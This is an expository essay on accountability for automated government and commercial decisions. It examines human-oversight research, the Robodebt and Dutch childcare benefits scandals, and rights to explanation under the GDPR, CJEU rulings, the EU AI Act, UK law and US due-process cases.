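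Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms, and concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen had members of the public predict how risky defendants were, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score also influenced them more strongly towards predicting high risk when the defendant was black.

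Professionals may not do much better than those lay participants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They followed the recommendations of a discriminatory system as often as those of a fair one.

Green also objects that the promise of human review makes people comfortable with systems that agencies should not use. The experiments on fairness, in which even minimal review closed the gap between human and machine decisions, suggest that he is right to worry. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the use is appropriate and that its reviewers can catch errors, and then to submit this evidence for public approval. This would move the burden from the reviewer to the people who designed the reviewer's job.

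In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how reviewers become "moral crumple zones" when a system fails. They absorb the blame, though they had little control over the system, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the crumple zone of a car collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the plane. The pilots' errors received much more attention than how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

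A referee in Nevada could end up in the same position. If she approves a wrong recommendation after five minutes, her signature will be on the ruling, although someone else set the five-minute target. A reviewer should answer for a decision only if she has the time and information to disagree with the machine and doesn't suffer for doing so. Otherwise, the person who set the target should answer for the decision.

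### Hiding behind the system

Institutions can shift blame onto software as well as onto a junior person in the crumple zone. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. On their account, someone launders their agency if they are responsible for an outcome, hand the task to some process, and present that process as neutral or reliable in a way that obscures their responsibility.

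A lender can use software without laundering its decisions. If it tells the applicant from district D that its managers chose to deduct 30 points for her address, it has hidden nothing. Telling her only that "the system" declined her is laundering, because it leaves out the manager who added the district. The employee who says this on the phone may know nothing more, in which case the person responsible for the laundering is whoever left the employee without a fuller explanation. Organisations can use committees, consultants and old rulebooks for the same purpose, so the practice did not begin with computers.

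There is some evidence that companies get less blame for discrimination when an algorithm makes the decisions. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about companies whose hiring discriminated by gender. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm had made the decisions. When it was an algorithm, they were less outraged, less inclined to hold the company responsible and less likely to find it legally liable. The main reason was that they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when a person did.

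It makes sense to be angrier at a bigot than at a formula. But the company chose the formula, and women who lose jobs because of it are no better off than women rejected by a prejudiced manager. If outrage pushes companies to change, an employer can discriminate through software and face less pressure to stop.

Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha found a different pattern in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). In two experiments with 200 people each, participants read about bail decisions that a person or an AI had made or advised on, and rated eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed the AI about as much as the person. They thought the person had more responsibility in other senses, such as a duty to make sure things go well, but they expected both to justify their decisions. The two sets of results are compatible because a wrong bail decision does not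 suggest prejudice the way rejecting women does.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Whether a system could explain itself made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users. These studies also used vignettes, but the result suggests that explanations alone may not direct blame to the right place.

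### The Robodebt rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually good test of these ideas because its rule was simple and a public inquiry investigated it in detail. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and the Department of Human Services ran it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported on how the scheme came about and why it lasted until November 2019.

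Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the report's overview, which describes the process. A computer compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the computer divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. The person was treated as overpaid for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

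Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging gives the right answer only for those with steady earnings. Suppose a woman receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. (These amounts are invented.) She earns nothing for 13 fortnights, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13. She has been paid correctly throughout. But the tax record shows $26,000 for the year, and the computer calculates:

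average income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425

alleged debt = 13 × 425 = $5,525

A 10 per cent penalty brings this to $6,077.50, although she owes nothing. If she doesn't pay, the department can send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

Officials had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that it matched what they had earned. Compliance officers had examined the file and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 files for each year of discrepancies. By late 2016, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

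The government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The robodebt scheme was supposed to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million and cost $971 million, according to InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). The commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving notices of alleged debts.

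### Who knew

Officials had warnings from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the plan did not fit the law. But the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials calculated overpayments would not change. A pilot then produced results that the commission called alarming. They implied that at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably wrong.

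In January 2017, an employee at Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, told a journalist about incorrect debts and said that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence people had already supplied. Some staff saw the errors but lacked permission to correct them. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the commission's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", but Centrelink already had people in the loop.

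Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge of the department, dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about the whistleblower, but it did not address the incorrect debts. The commission found that he knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate notices. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated later that year, officials in both departments misled the Ombudsman's office, and the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice.

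In Bovens's terms, the scheme had plenty of forums, since a cabinet committee, an ombudsman and a tribunal could all ask questions or pass judgement. The committee and the ombudsman got false or incomplete answers. Some tribunal members ruling on the debts found averaging unlawful in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department carried on.

### Who answered

Taxpayers bore most of the cost of redress, including the repayments, a 2020 class action settlement and a further $475 million in compensation that the government agreed to in 2025. Consequences for individuals were slower and lighter. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found that seven current or former officials had breached their obligations. The final number was twelve. Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote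 those who still worked for them. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could also face disciplinary findings.

Ministers answered mainly to the Royal Commission and to the press. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, who had taken over the portfolio, quoted the commission's findings on two of them. The commission rejected as untrue Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. It found that Stuart Robert, who had also run the department, publicly cited statistics about the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right", and it did not accept that supporting government policy required him to do so.

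Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first refused to investigate, reasoning that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully and that the NACC could not impose sanctions. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not.

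The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts could not use key admissions that witnesses had made during the investigation. An inquiry that can make people answer questions may learn more about what happened, but prosecutors may then be unable to use those answers to establish blame. Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision not to refer the pair "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

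The investigation also held all its hearings in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* notes that the law allowed public hearings in exceptional circumstances, but argues that the commission applied this exception too narrowly. The commission published a long report with its evidence and reasons, so the public can assess its conclusions, but the private hearings make it harder to tell how rigorously it questioned the witnesses.

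### What interpretability would have added

Robodebt was simple enough to understand without special interpretability methods. It had no learned weights, and its main calculation was dividing annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It also didn't create a responsibility gap, since officials had set the rules that the computer applied.

An explanation would have helped the people who received the letters. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) points out that the letters did not say how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients could not assess whether it was wrong. The woman in the example would have seen the mistake at once if her letter had said "we have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year". She would still have needed to prove when she started work.

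An interpretable rule helped much less inside the government, where the relevant officials already understood averaging. The cabinet committee and the Ombudsman could have understood it quickly, but they needed someone to tell them the truth about it, so interpretability made accountability possible but did not ensure it.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes that systems trained on data behave less predictably than those that people program by hand. Had the department used a trained system, officials could have said that its errors surprised them, and investigators would have struggled to show otherwise. Because Robodebt was programmed by hand, the dispute was about who had seen the legal advice and what they did with it, which investigators can settle using emails and witnesses.

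The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules for experts to examine, and that a public body audit such systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, writes that the reforms that followed protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. That seems right, since much of the trouble began with pressure to find savings and staff who knew that bad news was unwelcome.

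### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell deep into debt.

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system included a model that learned from past cases. From 2013, it gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to an official for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the score reflected a real warning sign or only the applicant's citizenship.

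Explaining the score would therefore have helped more than in Australia, because it would have shown officials that citizenship affected the result. But it would not have changed the rule that a family could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake. People had adopted that harsh reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. Australian ministers faced no consequence nearly as visible. But the resignation came two months before an election that was already due, and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government.

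## What the law requires of automated decisions

The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair came years after people had lost their money. Lawmakers have also tried to help people sooner, by giving decision-subjects rights they can use as soon as they receive a decision. A rule can entitle someone to a model explanation, a justification, a human decision-maker, or contestation, meaning a challenge heard by someone who can change the decision. A lender could provide any one of these without the other three.

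### Why officials have to give reasons

Courts and agencies had to give reasons long before they had software, and supporters of a right to explanation often assume that reasons from a machine would do the same work. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, test this assumption by asking what reasons do in law. They find four functions:

- Reasons improve decisions, because an official who must write them down thinks more slowly and looks for a result she can defend.
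- They support due process, because people can argue against reasons they know, and a higher court has a record to review.
- They respect human agency, by treating the decision-subject as someone who can understand and criticise a decision, and the official as someone who acts for reasons.
- They strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons.

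Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explaining AI to ordinary users serves only to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A model does not become more careful because someone will explain its output later, and it has no colleagues whose opinions could influence it. Most explanation methods give only a rough approximation of the model, which an expert can use as a clue but a layperson may not understand. The researchers also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency, though they leave that question to philosophers.

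A fluent explanation can make a decision look authoritative whether or not the decision is right, so explanations can still serve this function when they fail at their others. It is also the function that most helps the institution. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a survey of several decades of research on explanations, which found that work on transparency had levelled off or declined while work on trust and persuasion had grown sharply.

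In their argument about better decisions, they treat the model as the decision-maker. They allow that explanations might influence the people around it, such as designers, but expect the effect to be small. For a simple system, the effect could be large. A manager who wants to deduct 30 points from everyone in district D might reconsider if every refusal letter had to mention the deduction.

The best argument for explanations is due process. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) cite Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's view that contesting a decision without an explanation is a "meaningless endeavor". A litigant who doesn't know how software profiled her for the judge cannot say what is wrong with the profile. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that contesting a decision can be valuable because it corrects errors or because it shows respect. If only errors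 matter, explaining the system to an auditor might be enough, but if respect matters too, the litigant herself should get an explanation even when it won't change the result.

"Meaningless" is a little strong, since Mark needs only his own data to get the typing error corrected. But Dina can't contest the deduction for living in D until someone tells her about it, and she doesn't need a chart of the model to understand it.

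### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

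That list does not include an explanation, but the longer list in Recital 71 does. Recitals introduce the regulation and help courts interpret it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* notes that they are usually not binding, though countries differ on this, and calls the result a "strange mishmash of texts".

Article 15(1)(h) gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular result. Under the first reading, the lender would only have to tell Dina that it considers employment, payment history and address, while under the second it would have to tell her something about how these led it to refuse her.

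### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

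If the credit agency SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender would not normally have the information SCHUFA held. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

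The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, some countries had treated the equivalent rule as a ban and others as a right to ask for a human. On the court's reading, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless it fell under one of the exceptions. A national law that authorises such scoring must give people the same minimum rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

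The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that calculates the score, the role Northpointe had in *Loomis*. But the duty depends on how much lenders rely on the score. If lenders often approve people with poor scores, the company could argue that they do not draw strongly on its scores, and the people they refuse might then have no right to an explanation from it.

The case also involved a German statute that comes closer than the GDPR to requiring a justification. Lenders could use a score only if the data behind it were "demonstrably relevant" to predicting the person's behaviour, based on a scientifically recognised statistical method. A score could not rest on addresses alone, and a company that used addresses at all had to tell people beforehand. Under these rules, Dina's lender would have had to tell her that it used her address. It would also have had to show that the address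 helped to predict repayment, which it could not do. However, the German court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR, because the statute regulated how lenders used scores and not how companies produced them.

### An explanation for a ten-euro contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which hardly explained the refusal.

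An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK a proper explanation, but the agency provided nothing more. CK went to court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed her data, the formula, and her value for each factor. The list also included scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

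The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the dispute over Article 15(1)(h) by holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced in their case. The court reasoned that the right's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

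The explanation must describe, briefly and plainly, the procedure and principles "actually applied", and show which of the person's data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. An organisation cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. A lender that cannot find a way to explain a model with thousands of inputs might therefore have to choose a simpler one.

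The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. Whether plausible explanations suffice is one of the main open questions about explanations of AI in court, according to Metikoš and van Domselaar. One of their examples is INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model judges whether cases have legal merit and writes reasons for its answer. Under the ruling, sound reasons should not be enough if they don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

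But the CJEU also suggested that telling someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness described earlier. The lender could list the data it used and tell Dina to wait five more months, without saying how much her address counted against her or why it counted at all.

The ruling requires a model explanation and ties it to the right to contest a decision, but it does not require a justification. Article 22 gives Dina that right but sets no standard for judging her challenge, so it doesn't require a justification either. A member of staff could look at her file, confirm that the software had applied the rule correctly and refuse her again. She would have a stronger case under discrimination law if most people in D belonged to one ethnic group.

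The court demands more of organisations that claim trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. An organisation that claims secrecy must instead show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. It must do the same with other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK might never see the formula, but an independent body could check whether the agency was entitled to withhold it.

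### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's right has a large gap because it covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that in a courtroom it would apply only to a robot judge, while the systems courts use assist human judges. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, predicts how cases will end but can provide only a general explanation of how it works.

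*Enslaving the Algorithm* describes France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which entitles people to an explanation when a public body uses an algorithm in a decision about them, even if an official makes the final choice. The body must say how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and how the algorithm processed them. Where appropriate, the body must also give the weights the algorithm applied to that person. This is the fullest explanation of a model that any of these laws requires, but the Act does not apply to private companies and exempts some areas, such as national security.

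The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people a right of this kind against private companies. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects her. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and the courts. She is entitled to learn what part the AI played in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements could include the decision-maker's reasons as well as the model's output, but the decision-maker only has to state the reasons, not show that they were good.

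The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. Robodebt's income averaging and the invented lender's original formula would therefore probably fall outside Article 86. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to any automated processing of personal data.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone or amend Article 86. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms, so on paper people already have the right in Article 86.

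An organisation that did not want to explain a decision would still have two arguments, both of which a court would have to settle. First, it could say that there are no high-risk systems yet for Article 86 to cover, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed parts. Second, it could rely on an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, to which the Act applies only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that kept an old model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

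The July 2026 Omnibus did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed rewording the GDPR's Article 22 as a list of cases in which full automation is allowed. That proposal would also let companies automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition with permission to automate most significant decisions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so having someone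 glance at the screen and sign should not be enough to escape the rules. British courts are not bound by the CJEU's recent rulings, so they could interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved" more narrowly than the judges did in CK's case.

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. Its credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. People can also sometimes challenge a public body under the Constitution, which forbids the state from taking someone's property without due process. Teachers in Houston brought such a challenge in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

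The school district rated its teachers with software from SAS that compared their pupils' progress in tests with expected progress. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the method secret, the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without running the whole analysis again, which would be expensive and might change every other teacher's score.

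The teachers argued that the scores were a bad way to judge teaching and that nobody could check them. The judge rejected the first argument because the Constitution requires only that a policy be rational, and even a crude measure can be rational. He allowed the second to go to trial because a teacher who can't check a score has no real way to show that it is wrong. He added that SAS could keep its secrets, but the remedy might then be for the district to stop using the scores for such decisions. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

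In Houston, due process required that teachers have a chance to contest decisions and enough information to do so effectively, but it required hardly any justification. The teachers could bring the claim only because they worked for a public body and had a legal interest in keeping their jobs. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* required less, although the defendant was facing prison.

California took a different approach in September 2026, with a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a law guarantees a human decision-maker, but it would not by itself help someone in the Houston teacher's position, because a head teacher who signs the dismissal may understand the score no better than the teacher does.

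| Rule | Model explanation | Justification | Human decision-maker | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No | No | On request | Yes |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | No | No | Provides information for it |
| German scoring statute | Only notice that addresses count | Data must be relevant | No | No |
| French law on public bodies | Yes, with weights where appropriate | No | No | Provides information for it |
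| AI Act Article 86 | In outline | No | No | Provides information for it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | No | On request | Yes |
| US credit law | Principal reasons | No | No | No |
| Due process in Houston | Enough to check the score | Bare rationality | No | Yes |

These rules rarely require justification, partly because other laws deal with it. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment, whatever software the judge has used. A private lender has much more freedom to choose the grounds for its decisions, provided it doesn't discriminate.

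### Rights that few people use

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn in *Enslaving the Algorithm* of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives the illusion of a remedy without improving anything. They compare it with online consent, which was supposed to protect people's privacy but now mostly protects companies, because hardly anyone reads the policies they agree to. Similarly, a lender could cite its explanations as evidence of fairness even if nobody could act on them.

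Even requesting one's own data takes a lot of time and persistence. According to Edwards and Veale, very few ordinary people do it, and those who use the right effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how the company handles data. They expect even fewer people to ask for explanations. This is their general impression, not a count, but the court record is consistent with it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that OQ's case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

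People who do use these rights can wait years for a result. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK had already won in Austria in 2019, but the CJEU didn't rule on what the agency had to tell her until February 2025, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling. Her case concerned a phone contract worth €120 a year, and few people would pursue a claim that small for so long.

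However, a right that few people use can still help many others. CK's case, for example, now governs what people throughout the EU can ask of companies that make automated decisions about them. The warning about illusory remedies applies better to someone like Dina, who might get a correct explanation of her own refusal and still be unable to show that the rule was unfair. Edwards and Veale observe that even researchers with the whole dataset can struggle to find bias.

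They therefore want more attention to measures that work before anyone is harmed. The GDPR already requires organisations to do an impact assessment before processing data in ways likely to put people at high risk. An assessment could lead the lender to drop the deduction for D before Dina applied, whereas an audit of its decisions would come after it had refused her. Mark would still need an individual right to see and correct his data.

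One weakness of impact assessments is that the organisation usually writes its own and need not publish it. Officials can ignore a bad result, as they did with Robodebt's pilot. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, but only if the auditor can get the records and someone has to act on the findings. The AI Act will require some organisations to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it, but the Omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027.

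A complaint from one person can also lead to a wider investigation. European data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need from an organisation, including material it would never show an applicant. If Dina complained about her refusal, the regulator could test the district rule on everyone the lender had scored. That would take staff and expertise, and Edwards and Veale say these authorities are often short of both.
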